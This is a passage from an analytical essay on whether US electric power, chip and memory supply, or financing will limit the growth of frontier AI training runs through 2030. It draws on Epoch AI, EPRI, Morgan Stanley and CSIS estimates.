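Power would grow much less than compute, for three reasons. Chips were becoming 1.28 times as efficient each year, which Epoch rounded to a fourfold gain by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again. Training runs were getting 20% longer each year, so a run in 2030 would last about three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so a 5,000-fold increase in compute would take about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 GW, up from 27 MW.

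Epoch describes the whole factor of 24 as a gain in efficiency, but part of it comes from running for more days, which reduces the power a run draws but not the energy it uses. At full power, the 2030 run would use about 30 TWh over seven months, compared with less than 0.05 TWh for Llama.

Epoch also thought that single campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely by 2030 and would allow training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The top figure is 30 times the bottom one, though the power differs only fivefold. Most of the remaining difference comes from the length of the run, which Epoch varied from two to nine months. On its assumptions, a 5 GW campus would perform 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days and need more than 300 days for 2 × 10²⁹. A run spread over several sites could use 2 to 45 GW.

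Epoch's campus estimate implies that 1 GW will yield about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days by 2030. Blackwell chips at 40% utilization yield half of that. At 1.28-fold growth a year, chip energy efficiency doubles in about three years, so it is roughly on schedule to meet the estimate.

### The 2025 revision

The study for EPRI worked with growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency)

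If compute grows fourfold a year while runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient, power grows 2.27-fold. The power used by the largest runs had been growing about 2.2-fold a year, so the equation fits the past fairly well.

For the years to 2030, the study kept growth in compute at 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. It projected that chip efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year. The lower figure averages the two historical trends, and the higher one adds the gain from switching to 8-bit arithmetic, spread over five years. The main revision was to the length of training runs, which the study projected would grow by only 10–20% a year.

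Training runs had already reached about 100 days. According to the study, they cannot get much longer because competing developers release new models every few months, and because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a run longer than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by one that started later and finished on the same day. With 15% annual growth in length, runs would last about 200 days by 2030. If developers can't spread the work over more time, they need more power at once.

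The researchers drew values at random from these ranges many times and calculated the growth in power for each draw. The median was 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of the results were between 2.2 and 2.9. This puts the largest run at 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030, a range that includes the earlier estimate of 6 GW. Epoch AI notes that the lower end is consistent with the data centers companies have announced and the upper end may not be feasible.

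Both ends of the 2030 range depend on where the trend starts. The study's trend line is at about 80 megawatts at the beginning of 2025, but Grok 3's training run was already using 150 megawatts. Starting from there would nearly double the range, to about 8–31 GW. That may be too high, since one unusually large run is a poor guide to the trend.

Evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With the middle values for efficiency and run length, that rate would raise the 2030 estimate from about 9 GW to 21 GW. Construction has been slower. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, which is close to the bottom of the study's range.

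PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported in April 2025 that the largest AI computing cluster would need 9 GW in June 2030, extrapolating from past clusters. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest run in 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. These would need about 2.5 GW with Blackwell chips and less with newer ones, which is at or above the top of the 2028 range. New Carlisle already has a site with 1 GW of IT power, so the bottom of that range looks easy to reach.

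### Which input matters most

The growth of training compute affects the projections most. The table shows how much the 2030 figure changes when one input goes from the low end of its range to the high end and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Change in the 2030 power estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in training compute | 3.6–4.9-fold a year | 4.7-fold |
| Growth in chip efficiency | 33–52% a year | 1.9-fold |
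| Power of the largest run in early 2025 | 80–150 MW | 1.9-fold |
| Growth in run length | 10–20% a year | 1.5-fold |

For a developer with a fixed amount of power, the factors rank differently, and the length of the run matters most. A nine-month run provides 4.5 times the FLOP of a two-month run. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers multiplies the FLOP by up to 2, using Blackwell instead of the H100 by 1.7, and reaching 40% utilization instead of 30% by 1.3.

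A longer training run does not increase the computation a developer can do in a year, because it ties up chips that other work could use. The yearly total is therefore more useful than the size of one run for estimating a delay. Apart from power itself, chip efficiency has the most room to raise that total.

EPRI warns that the inputs to its equation affect each other, which matters a great deal in a shortage. The equation calculates power from an assumed growth in compute, but a developer short of power has to calculate compute from the power it can get. If its power grows by 50% a year instead of 160%, while chip efficiency rises by 33% a year and run length by 15%, its largest run grows 2.3-fold a year instead of fourfold. The developer could exceed that rate for a while by giving one run a larger share of its chips.

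### If no new power arrived at all

If US data centers got no additional power after a certain date, their computing capacity would still grow, because operators could replace old chips with more efficient ones on the same connection. If they replaced chips steadily, capacity would eventually grow as fast as chip efficiency improves, or about 26–40% a year. That would be far slower than the recent growth of OpenAI's capacity, which has been tripling every year.

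AI developers already replace older chips routinely. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. Older chips remain useful for other work, but in a power shortage they take up electricity that newer chips would use more efficiently.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, according to Axios, that Blackwell chips provide about half of all AI computing power, up from almost nothing in 2024. If H100s provided the other half, replacing them all with Blackwells would increase total computing power by about 36% without using more electricity. The next gain would have to wait for Rubin. The fleet has grown so quickly that few of its chips are very old, so replacement could add less than 26% a year at first unless operators discard chips that are only two or three years old.

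Replacing old chips is also an expensive way to add computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a new data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. An operator that replaces a gigawatt of H100s with Blackwells saves the $12 billion but loses the old chips' capacity, so it pays about two thirds more for each unit of capacity it adds than it would at a new site. Selling the old chips would recover some of the cost, but refitting the building would add to it, because the new racks need liquid cooling.

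Replacing old chips also reduces the loss from a partial shortage. A developer that has Blackwell chips on order and no site for them can install them in place of its H100s. For each missing gigawatt, it then loses a gigawatt of H100s, or about 0.6 million H100-equivalents, which is about 40% less than the 1 million that the same power would have supported in Blackwells. This works only while the developer still has old chips to remove, so in a shortage lasting several years it would lose more computation per missing gigawatt toward the end than at the start.

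## Which firms and uses go without power

If the US has 20% less power for AI than developers planned on, some chips stay off, but not necessarily those of the developer with the largest training run. That developer can take over capacity from other firms, or shift some of its own from less important work to the run. How well this protects the run depends mainly on the share of US AI power it needs.

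### The largest run's share of the total

Epoch AI estimated this share in its 2024 analysis. US data centers had about 40 GW of capacity, and at 15% growth a year they would have 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing, such as internet services and cloud software, would grow by 8% a year, from 37 GW to about 60 GW, which left 30 GW for AI. Epoch guessed that the best-resourced company would have a third of this and could put 80% of its share into a single training run:

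30 GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

The 80% comes from a rule of thumb that developers should spend about as much compute on serving models as on training them. Training compute was growing fourfold a year, so presumably a developer would be training its next model with about four times the compute it needed to serve the last one.

If these shares stay fixed, a 20% cut in AI power shrinks the run by 20%, to 6.4 GW. To keep the run at 8 GW, the company would have to raise its share of the country's AI capacity from 33% to 42%, or use its entire fleet for the run. Either would be difficult, because Epoch already assumed that the company has a large share of the country's capacity and uses most of it for one run.

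Real developers have more room because both of their shares are lower. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about a quarter, but its frontier lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of that. Shares of US compute are somewhat higher. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in the US in 2025. If all of OpenAI's chips were in the US, it used 13–20% of the US total.

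Training GPT-4.5 took perhaps 20–50% of OpenAI's fleet of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably from May to September 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents during 2024, so it had roughly 200,000 in the middle of the year.

The table shows the power available for the largest run in 2030, recalculated with these lower shares. It also includes a higher figure for US AI capacity, 50 GW, which Epoch AI and EPRI considered plausible in 2025.

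| US AI capacity in 2030 | Largest developer's share | Run takes 20% of its fleet | Run takes 50% | Run takes 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 GW | 15% | 0.9 GW | 2.3 GW | 3.6 GW |
| 30 GW | 33% | 2 GW | 5 GW | 8 GW |
| 50 GW | 15% | 1.5 GW | 3.8 GW | 6 GW |
| 50 GW | 33% | 3.3 GW | 8.3 GW | 13 GW |

The run's share of the fleet makes the most difference, and it is the number the developer controls. A developer that gives half its fleet to one run could make up for a 20% cut in the fleet by giving the run 62.5% of what remains.

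AI capacity has grown much faster than Epoch expected in 2024. The world's AI data centers reached about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Josh You*, Epoch AI's page of that researcher's findings. The US had about 15 GW of this if it has half of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch assumed in its work with EPRI, or 22 GW if it has three quarters. Even 50 GW in 2030 now looks low. Morgan Stanley's October figures imply that 73 GW of new US data center capacity will get power over 2026–28 despite the shortfall. If three quarters of this new capacity is for AI, the country will have at least 70 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2028. On Epoch's trend, the largest run that year would need 1–2 GW, less than 3% of the total. A national shortage of capacity is therefore unlikely to delay such a run, though a late connection at a particular site still could.

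### Taking capacity from other users

A developer short of power can rent chips that already have power in another company's data center. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI put the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

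Higher prices most affect those who earn the least from each chip. These probably include smaller language-model developers, companies that serve open-weight models, and users of AI in fields such as robotics and biology. Anthropic can outbid them because it earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

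A leading developer can also bid more for power itself. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million. Paying double for electricity is therefore worthwhile if it lets the data center open a year sooner, which is close to what Morgan Stanley's depreciation figures implied.

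Companies can outbid other firms only while those firms have compute to give up. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposed that the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If a power shortage cut the world's growth to 2.5-fold a year and the two companies kept quadrupling, they would reach 80% in only about three years.

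A firm is also more likely to lose access to chips it rents than to chips it owns. After early 2027, either side can cancel Anthropic's contract with xAI's parent company on 90 days' notice, and xAI, a competitor, might want its chips back.

Power could also be diverted from ordinary computing. Epoch AI's 2024 figures project that ordinary computing would use 60 GW in 2030, twice as much as AI, so a tenth of that power would make up for a 20% cut in AI power. Epoch mentioned this only as something cloud providers might do if AI proved more profitable. They would first have to refit the buildings for AI chips.

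A company can more easily take AI chips from its other products. In mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI compute for recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see, and it may have moved much of that to frontier AI since. Google gives about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, but it can't freely take that back because it has sold a lot of the capacity in advance, including at least $114.5 billion worth to Anthropic by 2033.

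### Building abroad

Developers can look for power in other countries, though few countries offer it sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large operator typically takes 24 months to get from project approval to the first running chips in the US, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians from completed and announced projects, and they leave out early planning.

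A foreign site therefore has little advantage over a typical US site, but may have a large advantage over a US site with a long wait for its connection. In the same financial model, the US ranks second of ten countries by the value of a new data center. With a one-year delay, it falls to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

The 22-month figure for the UAE does not account for the war between the US and Iran. A six-month construction delay, with higher building and insurance costs, would make a UAE site slightly less valuable than a US one. A one-year delay, with larger cost increases, would make it almost 8% less valuable. Iran's military has also publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data center in the UAE.

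Morgan Stanley expects only modest relief from abroad, since moving servers to Asia reduced its October estimate of the net shortfall by just 5 GW. A developer that starts a foreign project after its US connection is delayed still waits about two years for power, so it has to start well before the shortage arrives.

### Splitting one run among several sites

Many places may have a few hundred megawatts available even if none has several gigawatts. A developer can then train one model at several sites. In the simplest method, each site has a full copy of the model, processes part of each batch of training data, and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then combine their results and all make the same update before the next batch. This works well if exchanging the results takes much less time than processing the data.

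Distance sets a minimum time for the exchange. In 2024 Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop of optical fiber connecting the major US data centers. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and each synchronization needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-day run could include about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens (short pieces of text) in each batch, the run could reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times as large as the one Epoch projected for 2030.

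Bandwidth is a tighter limit because the sites have to exchange a value for every parameter. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, a single high-end network switch would need about 5 seconds per exchange, which would limit the largest feasible run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can use many switches in parallel, and switches are getting faster. Epoch expected connections of 4 to 20 petabits (10¹⁵ bits) per second between sites by 2030. Those would allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and even the low end is above the projected 2 × 10²⁹.

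A later, more concrete example from Epoch AI divides a 10 GW run among 23 sites in the eastern US, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 km of fiber. Processing a batch takes just under 5 seconds, and the data exchange between sites takes less than a quarter of a second at 6 petabits per second, so a 100-day run would last at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch doubts that these plants could supply that much power, but thinks developers could find similar amounts nearby.

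Companies already split some training among sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested the method on a model with 340 billion parameters at two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to connect large AI sites in different regions for training. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, says it has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Google and others were building interconnected gigawatt-scale data centers at the end of 2025.

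In a power shortage, the most useful way to split a frontier run would be across regions with separate power supplies, but the evidence that this works is weaker. Google's buildings were close together, Nvidia's run was a test, and Microsoft's network was still a plan. Developers also have good reasons to prefer one large campus, which has fewer network links that can fail and needs permits from fewer authorities. Epoch AI expects them to split runs only when they can't get enough power in one place.

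Splitting a run can make more of the grid's spare capacity usable. Epoch cites a 2025 estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing grid could supply another 76 GW of data centers if those data centers reduced their power use for about 22 hours a year. This is more than Morgan Stanley's estimate of the net shortfall, although the bank doubts such arrangements will help much.

### Moving power from customers to training

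A developer can also change what its own chips do. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, of which Epoch AI attributes $5 billion to research and training and $1.8 billion to inference. These figures are approximate because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and because Epoch had to assume that the company spread its research costs over two years. A tenth of the $5 billion paid for final training runs. The remaining $4.5 billion or so, roughly two thirds of all compute spending, went to experiments, synthetic data and other work.

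Tom's Hardware calculated from Anthropic's filing to list its shares that at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use, and up to 7% went to free access.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Inference for customers | Research, training and internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
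| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion (26%) | $5 billion (74%) |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about $7 billion (45%) | about $9 billion (55%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | up to $3.0 billion (34%), including free access | at least $5.9 billion (66%) |

The 2025 row combines reported total spending with an earlier projection for research, so it is the least certain.

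The largest reserve for a final training run is therefore the rest of the research budget. In 2024 OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final runs by redirecting a ninth of what it spent on experiments and other research. This protects the next model but slows work on later ones, because fewer experiments mean slower progress in algorithms.

The compute that serves customers is a smaller reserve and more expensive to divert. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from customers it served with $2.4 billion of compute, or almost $7 per dollar of compute. Moving half of that compute to research would have increased research compute by 20% but, at the average rate, lost about $8 billion in revenue, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill. The loss might have been smaller if the company had dropped its least profitable customers first. Ending free access would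 have increased research compute by up to 11% without immediately losing revenue, but some free users later become paying ones.

Anthropic needs revenue from its service to pay for more compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts by stated value will cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Several of these contracts require minimum payments even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. A developer that cut its service to get through a shortage could therefore find it harder to pay for new sites when power became available.

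The pressure to serve customers is also increasing. Anthropic told investors that demand exceeded its available compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold.

Some inference is also part of research. Anthropic's research share includes running its model Claude for its own staff. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and testing code, help with research and run on inference. Developers also use inference to generate synthetic data and, in reinforcement learning, to produce the many attempts at a task that a model learns from. A developer that turned off its internal inference to make one training run larger would slow the research for the next one.

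### How long reassignment can last

Epoch AI judged in 2025 that even if longer construction times slowed the growth of developers' total compute, developers might keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years. They would do this by giving training a larger share of the total.

The figures for GPT-4.5 lead to a similar result. Epoch estimated from OpenAI's spending that the company's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. For the largest training run to grow fivefold a year, its share of that stock would have to grow 2.3-fold a year. If the largest run started at half the stock, it would need all of it after about ten months. If it started at a fifth, that would take two years. Better chips would extend both times somewhat, because they give more FLOP for the same spending.

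OpenAI had more room to expand its largest training run in 2025 than these figures suggest. Epoch AI found that the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, the company's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Its largest run had become a smaller share of its compute, so later runs could grow for longer by taking compute from other work. But once a run uses as much of the fleet as the developer can spare, later runs can grow only as fast as the fleet does.

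## Whether power or something else sets the limit

A fleet of AI chips grows only when chips, electricity and money all arrive, and the scarcest of them sets the pace. A Stanford course page on AI computing compares the inputs to a chain that is limited by its weakest link. If each input is measured by the gigawatts of data center it could fill, the rule is:

computing capacity = the smallest of (chips, power, money)

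Suppose chips that need 50 GW arrive in a country that has 60 GW of power for them. All the chips run and 10 GW of power goes unused. If the country has only 40 GW, chips that need 10 GW stay off. The power supply is 20 GW lower, but computing is only 10 GW lower, because the first 10 GW wasn't needed. Below 50 GW, each missing gigawatt of power keeps another gigawatt of chips off, and buying more chips doesn't help.

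The rule is a little too strict because operators can adapt to a shortage. They can replace old chips with more efficient ones, or run chips below their rated power, which usually reduces speed by a smaller percentage than it reduces electricity use. The rule is also too lenient when applied to a whole country, because some of the 60 GW may be at sites with no finished building to house the chips. Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin, quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, thinks the shortage consists mostly of such local bottlenecks, since data centers are built faster than the grid around them.

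Growth rates are a poor guide to which input is scarcest. The Stanford page gives growth rates of 45% a year for chip production and 15% for energy capacity, and concludes that energy is the bottleneck. But the 15% is Epoch AI's 2024 projection for all US data centers. Epoch expected the capacity available for AI to grow by 47% a year, because AI was starting from only 3 GW. That is slightly faster than the page's figure for chips.

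### Epoch AI's ranking from 2024

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that power, chip production, training data and latency would each allow by 2030. Latency is the minimum time a model needs to process one batch of data before it can start the next. From these estimates, Epoch AI predicted that power would be the first limit and chip production the second.

| Limit | Supply for one training run in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
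| --- | --- | --- |
| Power, at several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The middle estimate for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On Epoch's assumptions, such a run would need about 27 GW, while the best-resourced US developer would have about 8 GW available for a single run. Chips therefore looked more than three times as plentiful as power. But the ranges overlap so much that power could easily be the more plentiful of the two. The comparison also counts chips made worldwide but only US power, and a developer could install some of its chips abroad.

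Epoch's estimate for chips depended mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the data a chip is working on, and of advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024 and planned to add 60% a year through 2026. One analyst firm expected HBM production to grow by 45% a year. Processors were a smaller problem, because two million H100s would take only about 5% of the capacity of the TSMC production line that made them. Epoch concluded that AI chip output would grow by 30–100% a year.

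### Chips and memory since then

Production has kept up with that forecast so far. In 2024 Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s that year. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold 3.4 million chips of its two main Blackwell models, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Each performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so together they equal about 8.5 million H100s. A Blackwell chip contains two large processors and an H100 has one, so packaging capacity must have grown faster than the number of chips. This evidence is indirect and ends in 2025, but it doesn't suggest that packaging fell behind.

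Memory looks tighter, though up to early 2026 it was probably expensive more than it was in short supply. It now makes up nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to a May 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Scarcity could explain that, but so could chips that carry more memory. A 72-chip rack of the newer Blackwell model holds 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with 13.4 for the older one. The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, or how fast they can move data in and out of memory, has also been growing 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for their computing power.

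Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks a memory shortage will soon become a bigger problem than power, and that memory and processors will be the limits by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a secondhand summary of an interview with him. He expects the US to add 20 GW of power a year without much difficulty. CSIS used data from Patel's firm when it argued in 2025 that electricity was the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing.

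His figure for power is lower than Morgan Stanley's. At 20 GW a year, the US would add 60 GW over 2026–28, while the bank's October numbers imply 73 GW. The bank predicts a shortage because it expects demand for 116 GW, or about 39 GW a year. So the two seem to disagree more about chip supply than about power supply. If limited memory supply keeps chip production well below the bank's forecast, much of the net shortfall will not reduce the amount of computation.

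New chips could make power more of a constraint again, even though they do more computing per gigawatt. S&P Global reports that a chip of Nvidia's Rubin generation draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, roughly double a Blackwell. If memory and packaging limit the number of chips, the same number of Rubins will need about twice the electricity. Nvidia claims that Rubin can train some models with a quarter as many chips, which would halve the power for a given run.

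### Whether the money will run out

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic announced $50 billion of spending on US computing. Investors have since agreed to lend almost that much, with about $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power and $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips (TPUs).

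In the chip deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The $4.5 billion is probably the best evidence for this, because those lenders relied on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips.

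This financing method may not be able to grow as fast as the industry. The partners want to support more than 20 GW of such projects through 2028. If Broadcom backed all of these projects on the same terms, it would be guaranteeing around $600 billion, minus what borrowers had repaid by then. Smaller companies already find money scarce. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck in an article about a panel with executives of CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. The article also cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion.

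Total spending suggests that money and power are about equally tight. Morgan Stanley's 116 GW is about 83 GW of IT power, which would cost $3.1 trillion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch also reports that the largest cloud companies are on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. If their spending grew at a similar rate in 2028, the three-year total would also be about $3.1 trillion, but that would cover everything they build worldwide.

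Outside lenders can add to this, as they did for Anthropic, and ordinary data centers cost less per gigawatt than AI ones. But if buyers could pay for only two thirds of the 116 GW, they would need 77 GW of power, just above the 73 GW that the bank's figures imply. Nearly all of the net shortfall would then disappear without any new power plants.

### Paying more for electricity

The main reason to think power won't be the limit for long is that it is cheap compared with the chips. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated what developers would spend if they paid for the power plants themselves. An H100 cost about $30,000 and needed 1.7 kilowatts. A gas plant cost $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 if it captured its carbon emissions, so each chip needed $1,500 to $4,000 of power plant. Running the plant added about $2,000 per chip. In total, power cost up to 20% as much as the chip with carbon capture, and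 12% or less without it.

The share rises because computation gets cheaper faster than it gets more energy-efficient. Computation per dollar doubles every two years and computation per watt every three. Over six years, a dollar buys eight times as much computation, and each operation needs a quarter of the power. Each dollar of chips therefore needs twice as much power in 2030, and the cost of power reaches 40% of the cost of the chips.

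Even then, developers could pay far above the market price for power. Doubling the cost of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by 17% at the 2024 ratio and by 29% at the 2030 ratio. Waiting a year often costs more than that, according to the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

Higher prices also encourage new supply. As Works in Progress explains, grid operators in the US power market use the cheapest plants first and pay every plant the cost of the most expensive one they need. A shortage therefore raises every plant's income and strengthens the incentive to build more. Higher pay could similarly increase the supply of workers. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the US has 800,000 electricians, and large salary offers should ease a shortage over the next few years.

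The US has built power plants this fast before. According to CSIS, it added over 220 GW of gas generation between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year, which is more than the annual demand Morgan Stanley now forecasts for data centers. Utilities can also keep old plants open. CSIS reports that before the AI boom they expected to close 70–100 GW of coal plants by 2035. New plants must first replace any coal plants that close, so postponing closures leaves more new generation for data centers. Utilities can only delay these closures, since about 70% of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old.

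Anthropic's five data centers are a small example of how an AI company can use money to get electricity. Three of them, with 58% of the capacity, belong to companies that started out mining bitcoin and already had large grid connections.

Epoch AI seems to have moved toward this view. In April 2025, according to PYMNTS, it expected developers to get the chips and capital they needed but to run into power constraints by 2030. That December, four of its researchers, Ho, Edelman, You and Denain, published an essay titled *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, with the subtitle "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think."

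The cost argument is limited because Epoch's 2024 calculation assumes that developers can keep buying power plants at roughly current prices. Epoch warned that going beyond about 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort, and Morgan Stanley's demand forecast for 2026–28 is already above 100 GW.

### Spare capacity on the existing grid

Developers may not need a new power plant for every data center. The estimate of 76 GW of spare grid capacity that Epoch AI cites comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues. The study covers the 22 largest balancing areas, the regions in which an operator matches supply and demand from moment to moment, which together serve 95% of US load. The 76 GW equals 10% of the country's peak demand, according to Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study*, and assumes that the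 new users give up 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption when the system is under stress. If they gave up 1%, or about 88 hours a year, the areas could take 126 GW of new demand, according to Utility Dive.

The estimate and CSIS's finding of effectively no spare capacity at the national level seem to conflict, but both are probably right because they consider different hours. The grid can be short of power in the worst hours of the year and have plenty in the rest. The total capacity of US power plants grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, but CSIS weighted each type of plant by the share of its capacity that grid operators can count on at peak demand: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and only 13% for solar. By that measure, capacity hasn't grown and may have fallen.

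The Duke figure is still an upper limit on what flexible connections could provide soon. Duke's Nicholas Institute, which produced the study, calls it a first-order estimate. The study totals capacity by balancing area, so it doesn't establish whether the lines to a particular site could carry another gigawatt. The 0.25% allowance is also an annual average, which bad years would exceed. If the six-day winter storm that worries Morgan Stanley required a complete shutdown, it would use up more than six years of the allowance. A developer could tolerate that, but it would have to accept the risk before building the site, and the utility would have to trust it to switch off.

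### What money does not speed up

People who hold the opposing view accept that developers can afford the electricity, but argue that most of the delay comes from steps that take years at any price. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that a transmission line takes about ten years to complete and often meets political resistance, and that new power plants wait an average of five years for permission to connect to the grid. A developer can't pay to skip the engineering studies or move ahead of earlier applicants.

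Equipment has a similar problem. When CSIS was writing, the main makers of gas turbines had orders stretching past 2028. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but one ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030. A developer that pays more may get a turbine sooner, but another buyer then has to wait. US data centers as a whole gain power if that buyer is a foreign utility, but not if it is another US data center.

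Transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, took 24 to 30 months to deliver before the AI boom and now take four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. The paper also reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and attributes this to power equipment. China is the world's largest producer of that equipment. But delaying this capacity reduces the computation available only if the chips for it would have been ready on time.

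Local opposition can get worse when developers pay more. *The Real AI Bottleneck*, an anonymous newsletter by rokosbas, reports that wholesale electricity prices near data center clusters have risen by up to 267% over five years, that households bear the cost, and that opponents have blocked or delayed over $60 billion of projects. A 2025 executive order sped up federal permits, but it mostly doesn't cover connection queues or local land-use disputes. The blocked or delayed projects still represent a modest amount of capacity. At Epoch's costs, $60 billion buys about 1.6 GW of IT power if that figure includes the chips, and about 5 GW if it covers only the buildings.

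These obstacles are strong evidence that power will be the limit over the next two or three years, but weaker evidence that it will be in 2030. Epoch thought developers could expand the power supply rapidly within three to five years of deciding to, mainly with gas and solar. Many of them made that decision in 2024 or 2025, so the new supply should start to arrive between 2027 and 2030. Power is therefore most likely to be the limit before that supply arrives, especially at sites that depend on the grid. Whether it remains the limit depends on how fast chip production grows in the meantime. Anthropic expected US AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, and Morgan Stanley's later forecasts are far higher.

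### How to tell which limit applies

The clearest sign of a power shortage would be chips in storage because no site has power for them. CSIS reported this at the largest cloud companies in 2025. If chips were the limit, there would be finished data centers with power but no chips to install. To confirm a power shortage today, someone would have to compare the number of stored chips with normal stocks, since chips always spend some time between delivery and installation, and check that the sites lacked power rather than a finished building or cooling system.

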